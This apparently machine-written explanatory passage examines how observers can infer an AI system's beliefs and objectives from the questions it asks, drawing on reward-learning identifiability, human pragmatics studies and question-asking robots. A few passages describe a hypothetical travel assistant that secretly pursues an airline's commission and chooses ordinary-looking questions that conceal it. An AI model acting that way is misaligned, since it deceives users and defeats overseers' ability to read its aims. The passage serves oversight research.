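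Even so, the clicks could not distinguish some rules. For 25 of the 28 people, the best fit was a setting at which two of the standard rules recommend exactly the same clicks, so more clicks could not favour either. More data can also make an observer confident in a rule that the searcher isn't using. In a simulation, the researchers generated clicks from one rule and then left that rule off the list of candidates. The inference usually kept both remaining rules plausible after ten clicks, but after 1,000 it settled almost entirely on one of them in eight of the nine settings they tried.

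### Questions that fit more than one explanation

The same problem arises with the travel assistant. Suppose it asks the ticket question first, and the observer no longer knows its belief. The assistant may be nearly sure of the answer, putting the chance of needing a refundable ticket at 10%, but treat a mistake as very serious, with a penalty of 20. Or it may have no idea, putting the chance at 50%, and treat a mistake as minor, with a penalty of 4. The ticket question is worth 2 in both cases (0.1 × 20 = 0.5 × 4 = 2), so the assistant asks it first with the same probability, 0.82. Repeating the booking therefore never changes how plausible the two explanations are relative to each other.

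Reluctance to interrupt can look like indifference to the outcome. Suppose an assistant must either ask about the seat or book straight away, and asking is worth half the penalty it assigns to a wrong seat. If that penalty is 1 and the penalty for interrupting is 0.7, the net value of asking is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. If a second assistant assigns penalties of 0.2 and 0.3, the net value is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. Both assistants ask 45% of the time, though the first gives five times as much weight to getting the seat right.

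An observer can also mistake the acquisition rule for the objective. An assistant that maximises information gain prefers the seat question whatever a wrong ticket costs. Suppose the observer thinks the assistant is equally likely to follow this rule or the value of information, and models both with the same temperature, using bits in place of value for information gain. Starting from 0.5, the probability of high stakes then rises to 0.60 after a ticket question, instead of the earlier 0.66, and falls to 0.40 after a seat question, instead of 0.24.

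Reward-learning researchers call this problem partial identifiability, meaning that several reward functions fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of data unchanged. One of these changes resembles the ticket problem. If an action can have several outcomes, only the average reward across them affects the agent's choice, so reward can move from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same. In the paper, the probabilities of the outcomes are fixed. Someone interpreting questions can go wrong in more ways, because the probabilities are part of the asker's beliefs and are also unknown.

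Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm if all the candidates lead to the same result in the intended use. An observer who only wants to predict how the assistant will open the next, similar booking can ignore the tie between 20 and 4. The tie matters when circumstances change. Suppose the assistant learns that a quarter of travellers on a certain route need refundable tickets, and adopts that figure. The ticket question is then worth 5 under the first candidate and 1 under the second. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) reports that researchers who tried to transfer a learned reward function to a new environment had this problem. It especially affects overseers, because they most want to predict what the assistant will do in new situations.

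Noise in the system's choices can help reveal its aims. An assistant that never errs opens with the ticket question whether the penalty for a wrong ticket is 20 or 10, because the question is worth more than 0.5 either way. A softmax assistant opens with it 82% of the time when the penalty is 20 and 62% when it is 10, so the frequency of its lapses shows how much the ticket matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved more generally that complete knowledge of softmax behaviour is enough to rank every possible way of behaving in that environment by how well it serves the agent's reward function, whereas knowledge of perfect behaviour generally identifies only the best ones.

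The proof assumes that the agent follows the softmax rule, and its guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. An observer who doesn't know the temperature also can't learn how large the losses are, only how they compare with one another, because doubling both the losses and the temperature would leave the assistant's choices unchanged.

### When the observer doesn't know how the system chooses

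These calculations all assume that the observer knows roughly how the system turns its aims into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what can be inferred without that knowledge. They divided an agent into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. Their first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question.

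The argument is about human preferences, but it also applies to the travel assistant. Suppose the assistant asks about the ticket, learns that the trip may fall through, and books a refundable fare. It may aim to get the user the right ticket and plan well. It may aim to get the user the wrong ticket but plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would serve that aim. Or it may have no aim and follow a script, which is the fixed habit that the first premise of query-based inference rules out. All three explanations fit every question, answer and booking.

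Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its aims, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning a sensible planner and a sensible reward function into their opposites takes only two extra minus signs. A bare script of the agent's behaviour is also one of the simplest explanations, because any other explanation must contain enough information to generate the same behaviour. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help either. The observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which aims are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and these can't come from observation alone.

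The theorem matters little for an explicit active learner, because its designers can read the planner in the code. Nobody wrote a language model's planner, but an observer can still make the mild assumption that the model's actions tend to promote its aims, which rules out the perverse assistant. Ruling out a script takes experiments that vary the assistant's information or the stakes. If its questions change sensibly in response, a script would need a separate entry for every case, and at some point it becomes more useful to describe the assistant as having an aim.

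A system's behaviour can also disprove the assumption that it consistently pursues something. Economists developed a test of this assumption for shoppers, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies it to radars that adjust themselves to their targets. The test checks for circular preferences. Suppose a user allows an assistant 60 seconds of questions a day. On Monday, a question about facts takes 20 seconds and one about style takes 10, and the assistant asks three about facts. On Tuesday the times are reversed, and it asks three about style. On each day it could have asked the other three questions and had 30 seconds left. If its beliefs and needs were the same on both days, and another question is always worth asking, no objective can explain both choices.

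When the behaviour passes the test, the result is a set of possible objectives. Krishnamurthy argues that a single best estimate isn't useful, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the options fits the behaviour equally well.

### What breaks the ties

The most direct way to separate stakes from uncertainty is to measure the belief independently. The observer could ask the travel assistant how likely the user is to need a refundable ticket. If it answers 10%, a question worth 2 implies a loss of 20, and if it answers 50%, a loss of 4. Any error in the reported belief carries over into the estimated loss. If the assistant reports 10% but its questions depend on an internal figure of 5%, the observer will estimate a loss of 20 when the true loss is 40.

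Another way to tell the two explanations apart is to vary the stakes. Doubling the loss from a wrong ticket doesn't help, because it doubles the value of the question from 2 to 4 under both explanations. Suppose instead that an insurer covers the first 4 points of any loss. If the assistant had 20 at stake and a 10% doubt, the question is still worth 0.1 × 16 = 1.6. If it had 4 at stake and a 50% doubt, the question is now worth nothing. The probability of opening with the ticket question is 0.75 in the high-stakes case and 0.38 in the low-stakes case, so five ticket questions in five such bookings would raise the probability of the high-stakes explanation from 0.5 to 0.97. This kind of experiment is much easier with software than with people, because an overseer can rerun the same booking a hundred times with one detail changed and count the questions.

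The user's answers provide a test without any intervention. Suppose the user replies, "I might have to cancel", and both assistants treat this as twice as likely from someone who needs a refundable ticket. The assistant that began at 10% moves to 18%, closer to an even split, so the value of a follow-up question rises from 2 to 3.6. The one that began at 50% moves to 67% and now leans towards buying the refundable ticket. Its chance of being wrong falls to a third, so the value of a follow-up falls to 1.3. The same hint therefore makes the first assistant more likely to pursue the subject and the second less likely. To use this test, the observer has to see the answers as well as the questions, as in the medical simulation, and know how the assistant interprets those answers.

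The point at which a system stops asking helps separate reluctance to interrupt from indifference. Reluctance affects every question, while indifference about seats affects only questions about seats. Suppose an assistant reliably asks any question whose value outweighs the burden of interrupting. If it asks about the ticket (worth 2) and the seat (worth 0.5) but not the meal (worth 0.05), it must put that burden between 0.05 and 0.5.

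*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) presents a general method for inferring the objectives of agents that gather evidence until they are ready to decide. The observer watches the same agent in several environments that differ in the penalty for each kind of mistake. In each environment, the agent's way of gathering evidence should serve it at least as well as the ways it used in the others. The observer rules out any set of penalties that violates this condition. The observer needs to see only the truth and the agent's final decision in each case, not the evidence the agent collected.

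The method requires at least two environments with different costs. Even with unlimited data, it returns a set of possible costs that explain the decisions equally well. Knowing how long the agent gathers evidence on average makes the set smaller. In a simulation with 100 environments and ten million trials, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy picked a single estimate from this set, and it came within about 4% of the true costs. But they had tried a range of values for a tuning parameter and reported the smallest error, which an observer who didn't know the true costs couldn't do. Few overseers will have ten million trials either, so the more practical lesson is that observing an agent under different stakes can provide information that more trials under the same stakes can't.

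### Questions that never come

A question that the system doesn't ask is also evidence, but only if some of the explanations under consideration predicted the question. If a travel assistant books an ordinary ticket without asking whether the user needs a refundable one, there are at least three possible reasons. It may be almost certain that the user doesn't need one, it may think a wrong ticket matters little, or it may never have considered asking.

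Suppose an interruption costs 1. An assistant that is 99% sure, with 20 at stake, values the question at 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. An assistant that has no idea, with 0.4 at stake, values it at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. When the choice is between asking and booking, softmax noise leads both to stay silent 69% of the time. An assistant that never thought of the question stays silent every time. If the observer considers the three equally likely to begin with, the probabilities change as follows:

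| Bookings without the question | Nearly certain | Indifferent | Never considered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

A long silence is evidence that the assistant is neither nearly certain nor indifferent, because a noisy assistant that had the question available would occasionally ask it anyway. This inference depends entirely on the noise, because at a temperature close to zero both of those assistants would always stay silent, just like one that didn't have the question available, and the observer would learn nothing. At any temperature, silence alone can't distinguish the nearly certain assistant from the indifferent one.

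An observer may also misread the questions a system asks if there are others it never considered. The softmax formula divides by a sum over all the available questions. If the seat question never occurred to the assistant, the ticket question was its only option, and the observer learns nothing about the stakes from its asking. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that a wrong assumption about the options an agent was choosing from can be catastrophic for this kind of inference. A language model could ask almost anything, so the observer can only guess which questions it considered.

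Overseers can test the explanations by changing what the assistant knows. If they add to the user's profile that the trip has an even chance of being cancelled, the question becomes worth 10 to the assistant that was nearly certain, and it should now ask. The indifferent assistant should still not ask. If a passing mention of refundable fares is enough to make the assistant ask, it had probably overlooked the question. A fourth explanation is that the assistant has a safe fallback and buys everyone a refundable ticket, which the booking would show.

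### Whether different objectives lead to different questions

The second premise of query-based inference, that different objectives lead to different queries, often holds in the simulations. A doctor who fears missing an illness tests differently from one who fears a false alarm, and an assistant with 20 at stake asks a different first question than one with 2 at stake. In both examples, the objectives differ in how much the answer is worth to the asker. The premise fails when two objectives give every available question the same value, and more questions of the same kind won't show which objective the asker has.

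This limitation is most serious for the objectives that would most worry an overseer. Suppose a travel assistant secretly favours an airline that pays commission on refundable tickets. If it means to sell one to every user, it has no use for the ticket question. It will tend to skip the question and book refundable fares regardless, which an overseer could notice. But if it sells them only to users who won't object, it needs to know how likely users are to cancel and how closely they watch the price, and an honest assistant might well ask about both. The agent on the grid that secretly wants corner B is in the same position. A system might also choose its questions to hide its aims, and Krishnamurthy discusses how a radar could do so.

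Even a successful inference doesn't establish whose objective the observer has found. A loss of 20 for a wrong ticket may be the assistant's estimate of the user's loss, or it may be the loss the assistant itself is trying to avoid. When the two differ, the difference is more likely to show in what the assistant does with the answer than in the question itself. The honest assistant and the one on commission may both ask whether the trip could fall through and hear that it certainly won't, but only the one on commission then books the refundable fare anyway.

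## How people infer knowledge and goals from questions

Most overseers will interpret an AI system's questions by intuition rather than with a softmax formula. They have plenty of practice, because people constantly infer what others know and want from the questions they ask. How much that practice helps depends on what the overseers assume about the asker.

*At the heart of human communication* defines theory of mind as the capacity to attribute mental states to others. One influential account of how people do this is inverse planning, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, trace to a 2009 paper by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum. An observer assumes that a person acts more or less rationally, doing what best serves their desires given their beliefs. The observer then looks for the beliefs and desires that would make the behaviour a sensible plan. If a colleague walks past the nearest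 café to reach one further away, she probably prefers the second café or thinks the first is closed. This is the same Bayesian inversion that recovered the travel assistant's penalties from its questions. According to *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, a wide range of work with adults and children supports the idea that people understand each other roughly this way.

### Why the price of information matters

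Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, tested whether people apply inverse planning to the search for information. Forty adults saw whether an explorer fetched a map before hunting for treasure on an island. They then judged how much the explorer already knew about the treasure's location and how much information the explorer thought the map contained. Their judgements correlated at r = 0.86 with those of a model in which explorers weigh what they would learn against the effort of learning it.

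The cost matters because ignorance doesn't always lead to a search, and knowledge doesn't always prevent one. People who lack information routinely go without it when it is too expensive, and people who have it often check anyway when checking is easy. Suppose the map is worth 3 to an explorer who has no idea where the treasure is, and 0.5 to one who is fairly sure. A short walk to fetch it costs 0.2 and a long one costs 4. If the explorer follows a softmax rule with a temperature of 1, and an observer starts at 50%, the observer's new probability that the explorer has no idea is:

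| What the explorer does | Short walk | Long walk |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the map | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Leaves the map | 0.12 | 0.43 |

Fetching a map is strong evidence that someone doesn't know the way if the map is far away, but hardly any evidence if it is nearby. Leaving the map behind is strong evidence that they know the way only if it is nearby.

An explorer who ignores a nearby map may already know what it shows or may think it is useless, which is why Aboody and Jara-Ettinger asked for judgements about both. Similarly, an assistant that never asks its user a question, even though asking would be easy, may already know the answer or may expect that the user doesn't.

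### The decision behind a question

A person who hears a question usually has a view about why it was asked. Van Rooy (2003), in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, argued that people ask questions because the answers help them decide what to do. A decision problem, in this account, consists of the actions open to the asker, how good each would be in each possible state of the world, and how likely the asker thinks each state is. Whether an answer is good depends on the decision problem. If a flight attendant asks a passenger stepping off a plane whether she knows where she is, "Helsinki" shows that she does, but if a taxi driver asks her the same thing as she gets out of the cab, that answer suggests that she is lost.

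One of van Rooy's examples has three equally likely states of the world. The action with the highest expected payoff, 3, would lose 2 in one of the states, where another action would gain 4. If the agent asks whether that state holds, a "yes" makes it switch actions and improves the payoff by 6. The chance of a "yes" is one in three, so the question has an expected value of 2. A "no" leaves the agent's plan unchanged, so an observer who saw only that case might conclude that the question had been pointless. Van Rooy's preferred measure also assigns the "no" a positive value, because it raises the expected payoff of the existing plan from 3 to 5.5.

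Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2015), in *Why do you ask?*, built this idea into a model with several layers. The bottom layer is a literal answerer, who gives a true reply without trying to be informative. Next comes an explicit answerer, who tries to be informative but takes the question at face value. Above that is a questioner, who has a private goal and imagines how the explicit answerer would reply to each possible question. Questions that should produce more information about the goal are more likely, and costly ones are less likely:

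P(question | goal) ∝ e^(expected information about the goal − cost of the question)

The top layer is a pragmatic answerer, who uses Bayes' rule to infer the questioner's goal from the question and chooses a reply that serves that goal.

Hawkins and colleagues had people play a guessing game to find out which answerer they resemble. A dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale were hidden behind four gates. The questioner had to find one animal but could ask only about a "dalmatian", "dog", "pet" or "animal", and the answerer opened a single gate in response. When asked about a dog, people strongly preferred to reveal the poodle, because a player looking for the dalmatian would have asked for it by name. They tended to reveal the cat when asked about a pet, and the whale when asked about an animal. The pragmatic model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.95, compared with 0.80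 for the model that uses only the questions' literal meaning.

The players could make these inferences because they knew which questions were available. Someone who didn't know that "poodle" was missing from the list would think either dog would do. An overseer of a language model usually doesn't know which questions were available to the model either.

People also use whatever else they know about the asker. In a 1979 study by Herbert Clark, researchers phoned liquor merchants and asked, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" Merchants were more likely to reply with a simple yes or no if the caller had begun by saying "I've got $5 to spend", and more likely to give the price if the caller had said "I want to buy some bourbon".

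### Working through the café case

The customer who asks for iced tea in a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay shows how the layers work together. *Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) models cases like this one, and Linglib, an online library of formal models in linguistics, has a simplified numerical version.

The values come from people's ratings of how happy someone who wanted one item would be with another. On a ten-point scale, a customer who wants iced tea values iced coffee at about 5.7, soda at 3.6, leaving with nothing at 3.4 and Chardonnay at 2.4. The barista can't be certain what the customer wants, but someone hoping for iced coffee would probably have asked for it. In the simplified version, the barista therefore gives iced tea a probability of 5/8 and each of the other drinks 1/8.

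Each drink the barista mentions takes effort, which counts as a loss of 1. The table shows each reply's expected value to the customer minus that effort, first for a barista who learns nothing from the question and thinks all four drinks equally likely, and then for one who infers the customer's goal from the question. The table omits the model's small term for how informative the reply is.

| Reply | Goal unknown | Goal inferred from the question |
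|---|---|---|
| "No" | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| "No", and offer iced coffee | 4.43 | 4.56 |
| "No", and offer soda | 3.87 | 3.24 |
| "No", and offer Chardonnay | 3.26 | 2.31 |
| "No", and list all three | 5.57 | 4.13 |

A barista who learned nothing from a customer's question would do best to list everything in stock. Offering only the iced coffee is the best reply once the barista has inferred what the customer wants.

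The full model predicted that 62% of replies would offer only the closest substitute, 22% would be a plain "no", 14% would mention something similar but less suitable, and fewer than 1% would list everything. In 30 such scenarios, the actual shares of people's replies were 52%, 20%, 18% and 10%, respectively. The model correctly predicted the most common reply but underestimated how often people list everything to be safe.

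A match between a model and people's answers doesn't prove that people think in these steps. Tsvilodub and colleagues, whose 2025 paper contains the café example, therefore asked 50 people to explain why offering the closest substitute was reasonable. Participants mentioned the customer's goals or preferences in 43% of the explanations, and features that matter for those goals, such as being cold and non-alcoholic, in another 20%. In 21%, they said only that the two items were similar. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this mild support for the model, which seems right.

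### Mistaking a gap for a noticed gap

Nobody asks about something they wrongly think they know, so a careful observer would distinguish what a person doesn't know from what the person knows they don't know. In *How do we interpret questions?*, Aguirre, Brun and colleagues (2022) call the latter Socratic ignorance and report that people often neglect it.

In one example, John leaves his laptop on the kitchen table and his phone in the drawer. While he is out, Melissa moves both to his room. John comes back, sees the empty table and asks, "Where is it?" He must mean the laptop, because he still thinks the phone is in the drawer. Melissa couldn't tell which he means just from what he doesn't know, since he doesn't know where either one is.

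In the experiments, participants watched a video of an actor who put two unfamiliar objects in boxes and left the room. Someone moved both objects. The actor returned and asked where "the tralet" was, and participants had to say which object was the tralet. In the first version, the actor could see one object but not the other, and 62 of 64 adults chose the hidden one. In the second, the actor could see neither object, but could see that one of them was missing from its original box. Only 45 of 64 adults chose the object that the actor knew was missing, and their average certainty was 57 out of 100, compared with 75 in the first version. Children aged five to seven succeeded in the first version but performed at chance in the second.

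A third version matters most for overseers. The actor could see one object and had no way of knowing that the other had moved, so he had no reason to ask about either. Yet 59 of 64 adults decided he was asking about the object that had moved, with an average certainty of 77. In a follow-up that let participants answer "none of the above", 57 of 64 still chose that object and three chose "none".

Adults can reason about Socratic ignorance, as the harder version shows, but they seem to give it less weight. Aguirre and colleagues suggest several reasons. Keeping track of what someone knows about their own ignorance takes more mental effort. Asking a question also implies that the asker knows what they are missing, and observers may go by that implication even when they know otherwise. The mistake is also mostly harmless in conversation, because the asker still learns something useful.

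An overseer who infers what an AI knows from its questions could come to trust it wrongly. Suppose a travel assistant has the correct hotel address and an out-of-date departure time that it takes to be current. It asks the user, "Could you confirm the details?" An overseer who can see both records will probably conclude that the assistant suspects the departure time, though it may ask for confirmation before every booking. If the user then supplies the right time, the booking is fine, but the overseer now believes that the assistant noticed its own error and may trust it to notice the next one.

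If people presume that an assistant knows what information it lacks, they could also take its silence to mean that it has everything it needs, since it would otherwise have asked. These are predictions, because Aguirre and colleagues tested only human speakers and didn't vary how competent the speaker seemed.

A sender's perceived competence does affect how people interpret other kinds of messages. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, participants had to work out which object an ambiguous message referred to. They were less likely to look beyond its literal meaning if they believed the sender was a four-year-old rather than an adult. An overseer who thinks of an assistant as a clever colleague may therefore read more into its questions than one who thinks of it as a crude program. People also differ in how readily they draw such inferences.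 Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, linked some of that variation to logical reasoning and theory of mind. Two overseers could reach different conclusions from the same record of questions, and the record would not show which was right.

### Language models as readers of questions

A widely used assistant asks more questions than any team could read, so overseers may want another language model to interpret them. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) compared people with language models on scenarios like the café and on a harder set in which the same question had a different purpose in different contexts. In an example from *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, by Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins, someone asks, "Do you have a blanket?",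 and you have bubble wrap, a pillow, a sleeping bag and a carpet. You should offer the sleeping bag if a friend is hosting a sleepover, but the bubble wrap if your roommate is packing a large mirror.

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the harder scenarios with various kinds of help:

| Who answered | Offered only the best substitute | Listed everything |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 3% |
| GPT-3, no help | 6% | 42% |
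| GPT-3, shown the reasoning for another case | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-3, shown a good answer to another case | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-3, shown both | 45% | 9% |

GPT-3 reliably picked the most relevant item only after seeing an example answer that did so. An explanation of the reasoning helped less.

However, an answer is only indirect evidence of what the answerer has inferred. In the café calculation, a barista who correctly infers the goal but finds talking effortless should list everything, because the full list is worth 7.13 to the customer and iced coffee alone is worth 5.56. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest something similar about the language models. The human participants had to type every word and couldn't copy and paste, whereas a longer answer may not have been any burden to GPT-3. Its lists therefore don't show that it failed to understand why someone wanted a blanket. An overseer could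 test this better by asking the model directly what the asker is trying to do.

The 2025 paper comes closer to that by testing parts of the inference separately. Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how happy a customer would be with each substitute, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.92. It was less reliable at judging whether a reply was true in the situation. When they had it suggest goals the asker might have, its suggestions were plausible but narrower than people's, mostly about getting the item or something with the same features. People more often imagined social circumstances, such as getting the item for a friend.

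Ordinary code then combined the language model's suggestions and ratings using Bayes' rule. This system matched people's answers about as well as the model that researchers had specified by hand, and better than a single prompt that walked GPT-4o-mini through the same reasoning. For oversight, the narrow range of goals is the more serious weakness, because Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a goal that isn't on the list. A model that mainly suggests goals close to the asker's literal request is unlikely to suggest that a travel assistant is trying to earn an airline's commission.

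Zhang and colleagues go further and use the language model to propose which mental states to consider. Their system starts with a simple explanation of someone's behaviour and adds beliefs, goals or earlier events if they make its conclusion certain enough to justify the extra complexity. It achieved the best results at the time on several theory-of-mind benchmarks, where language models working from prompts alone made systematic errors. But the system scores an explanation higher when its conclusion is more certain, whether or not it is correct. This is risky when interpreting questions, because two objectives can predict the same question equally well, and the observer should often conclude that they can't tell which one is behind it.

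GPT-3 and GPT-4o-mini are much less capable than the language models of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how often a current model would make the same mistakes. However, they do show which parts of the inference to test.

### What a question costs the asker

Asking a question takes time and effort and can be embarrassing, and observers take this into account when they interpret one. Hawkins and colleagues open their 2015 paper with a real exchange in which someone asks, "Are you gonna eat that?", and hears, "Go ahead." The asker wants the food but avoids an impolite request, and the answerer understands both the wish and the reason for putting it indirectly. In *Why do you ask? The informational dynamics of questions and answers* (2017), Hawkins and Goodman predict that people who expect this kind of understanding will choose questions that make their goals clearer. Such choices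 are part of the reason people can interpret each other's questions.

Even so, *Do people ask good questions?* (2018) reports that people had limited ability to compose the most informative questions themselves, though they strongly preferred the best questions when judging ones written by others. In the Battleship study, Llama-4-Scout had almost the opposite problem, since its drafts included good questions that it didn't reliably choose. An observer used to people might assume that someone who asks a weak question couldn't think of a better one, but that assumption would often be wrong for this model.

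The assumption that transfers worst to AI is that the asker weighs the drawbacks and benefits of asking as a person would. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that the effort people spend on producing and understanding language may have no clear counterpart in a language model. A model's readiness to ask comes from its training, its instructions and the product around it, and an overseer has no intuitions about those.

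The numbers from the map example show how large the error could be. Suppose asking a question is worth 3 to an assistant that has no idea what the user wants and 0.5 to one that is fairly sure. The overseer assumes that interrupting a busy person carries a penalty of 4, as it might for a nervous new employee, so when the assistant asks, the overseer concludes that there is a 90% chance it has no idea. If the assistant's actual penalty is 0.2, the right figure is 62%. If training has rewarded pausing so much that the assistant acts as though each question brought a reward of 1 instead of a penalty, it will ask 98% of the time when it has no idea and 82% of the time when it is fairly sure. The right figure is then 55%, barely above the overseer's estimate before the question. Silence from that assistant would be much stronger evidence. It would lower the chance that the assistant has no idea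 to 9%, provided that the question had occurred to it at all.

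## Questions designed to show what a robot has learned

The dish robot's owner misread its question because the robot had chosen it without regard to how it would look. To address this problem, Habibian and colleagues gave a robot a model of how an onlooker interprets questions, and had it favour those the onlooker would interpret correctly. They then measured whether real people could work out from the questions what the robot had and hadn't learned. Their study is the most direct test so far of query-based inference.

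Their robot communicates only through the movements it offers for comparison. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, call this implicit communication. In explicit communication, the robot shows what it has learned through a separate signal, such as highlighted regions on a screen. Habibian and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly designed question-asking robots to learn quickly, so whatever the person learns from the questions is a side effect.

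### A summary of the robot's belief

An observer couldn't guess the robot's whole belief about the weights, so Habibian and colleagues reduce it to what the robot would do. They draw many possible sets of weights from the belief, work out the best movement for each set, and measure that movement's features. The average of each feature, μ, shows what the robot would do if its owner let it work alone now, and the standard deviation, σ, shows how unsure the robot is about that part of the task.

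In the dish example, the distance from the stack averages 0 with a spread of 0, while the height averages 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. The robot would stack the plates under every set of weights it rates as plausible, but it might carry them low or high.

This summary leaves out the robot's doubts that don't affect its behaviour. If the robot doesn't know whether its owner cares slightly or intensely about stacking, but would stack the plates either way, the spread is still zero. That is harmless while the robot stays in the same kitchen, but it could matter in a new one where stacking conflicts with something else. The ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues studied can likewise become harmful when circumstances change.

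### How the imagined onlooker interprets a question

The model assumes that people expect a robot's options to look like what it has learned. If every option stacks the plates, the robot presumably knows about stacking, and if the heights differ, it is presumably unsure about height. The options in a question Q have their own average and spread for each feature, μ_Q and σ_Q. The closer these are to the robot's summary z = (μ, σ), the more likely the onlooker thinks the question is:

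P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

The squared term is a squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. The onlooker uses Bayes' rule to combine the last few questions, assuming the robot's knowledge didn't change between them.

Suppose the onlooker is considering two possibilities, each 50% likely. Either the robot is unsure only about height, with the summary above, or it is unsure about both features, with averages of 0.5 and spreads of 0.3. The robot then asks three questions of the same kind in a row:

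| Options in each question | Squared distance from "unsure about height" | Squared distance from "unsure about both" | New probability that only height is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height 0, on the stack; height 1, off the stack | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Height 0.2, on the stack; height 0.8, on the stack | 0 | 0.34 | 0.73 |

The first kind of question has the sharpest contrast in height and leads the onlooker to a false conclusion about stacking. Habibian and colleagues call the second kind a revealing question. It maximises the probability that the onlooker gives to the robot's true summary.

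Their example of a purely revealing question pairs a movement that starts low and then goes high with one that starts high and then goes low. Both stack the plates, so the owner can see that only the height is in doubt. But the average height is the same in both, so the robot learns nothing from the answer. The example fits the formula only loosely, because if the robot measures height as an average over the whole movement, the two options have no spread in height. In that case, the second question in the table is both clearer and more useful.

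As the robot learns, the questions that best match its belief become harder for the owner to answer. Once its spread in height has shrunk to 0.05, the best-matching pair has heights of 0.45 and 0.55. The owner can barely tell these apart, so the answer is little better than chance.

### Balancing information and clarity

The robot therefore scores each question on both counts:

score(Q) = I(Q) + λ · b(z*)

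I(Q) is the expected information gain, z* is the robot's true summary, and b(z*) is the imagined onlooker's belief in that summary after seeing the question. The designer sets λ. At zero, the robot only gathers information, and at very high values it only reveals what it knows. In the dishes example, a good compromise is to show one movement that stays low and another that goes high before coming down, both ending at the stack.

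The balance shifts during learning even though λ stays the same. Suppose λ is 1. At first, an informative but misleading question would yield 0.9 bits and a belief of 0.2 in the truth, while a clearer one would yield 0.5 bits and a belief of 0.5. The totals are 1.1 and 1.0, so the robot asks the misleading question. Later, when the robot can predict most answers, the questions would yield only 0.1 and 0.05 bits. With the same beliefs, the totals are now 0.3 and 0.55, so it asks the clearer one. Habibian and colleagues prove that the robot always moves towards revealing questions if the person's preferences stay fixed and their answers agree with those preferences, because the information left to gain shrinks towards zero.

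An overseer should therefore be most cautious about the earliest questions. The late ones are clearer, but they are closer to demonstrations of what the robot has learned, and they no longer show that it needs to know something. A robot that follows this rule has no built-in reason to stop asking, so its owner can't take silence as a sign that it has finished learning.

### What people inferred

Habibian and colleagues first tested whether people can interpret revealing questions. They recruited 50 people online to watch videos of a robot arm that was learning three preferences: how high to move, how far to stay from a ball, and whether to finish above a bowl. Each participant saw six sets of three questions. The robot was unsure only about height in half of the sets, and about both height and distance from the ball in the other half. Participants then rated how well the robot understood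 each preference on a five-point scale. On average, they rated it as less sure about the preferences it was actually unsure about, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). The survey included only revealing questions, so it doesn't show whether people would have done worse with ordinary ones.

A second survey, with another 50 people, compared questions that conveyed what the robot had learned about all three preferences at once with questions that covered one preference at a time. People interpreted both kinds about equally well (p = 0.66). Habibian and colleagues expect the all-at-once questions to stop working when there are many more preferences.

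Next they simulated 100 users, each of whom answered 20 questions from a robot arm and from a self-driving car. The simulated onlookers learned no more about the robot's learning from purely informative questions than from random ones. The robot learned about as slowly from purely revealing questions as from random ones. The combined rule did well on both measures, and it was more revealing than the purely informative rule at every λ they tried, from 0.5 to 1,000. Onlookers who remembered only the latest question never improved, but remembering three was enough.

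The combined rule's success in this simulation is weak evidence about people, because the simulated onlookers interpreted questions with the same formula that the robot used to choose them. The failure of the informative questions is more interesting, but it also depends on how the onlooker interprets questions. The onlooker here expects the options to resemble what the robot has learned, while an information-seeking robot chooses options that contrast with each other. The simulated car shopper in Keurulainen and colleagues' work instead looks for the belief that would make the options most informative. An onlooker like that might have learned a good deal from the questions that looked random here.

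### Teaching a real robot

In the first of two in-person studies, ten people taught a real robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects. They did each task twice, once with a robot that asked purely informative questions and once with a robot that used the combined rule. Each robot asked eight questions and then performed what it had learned.

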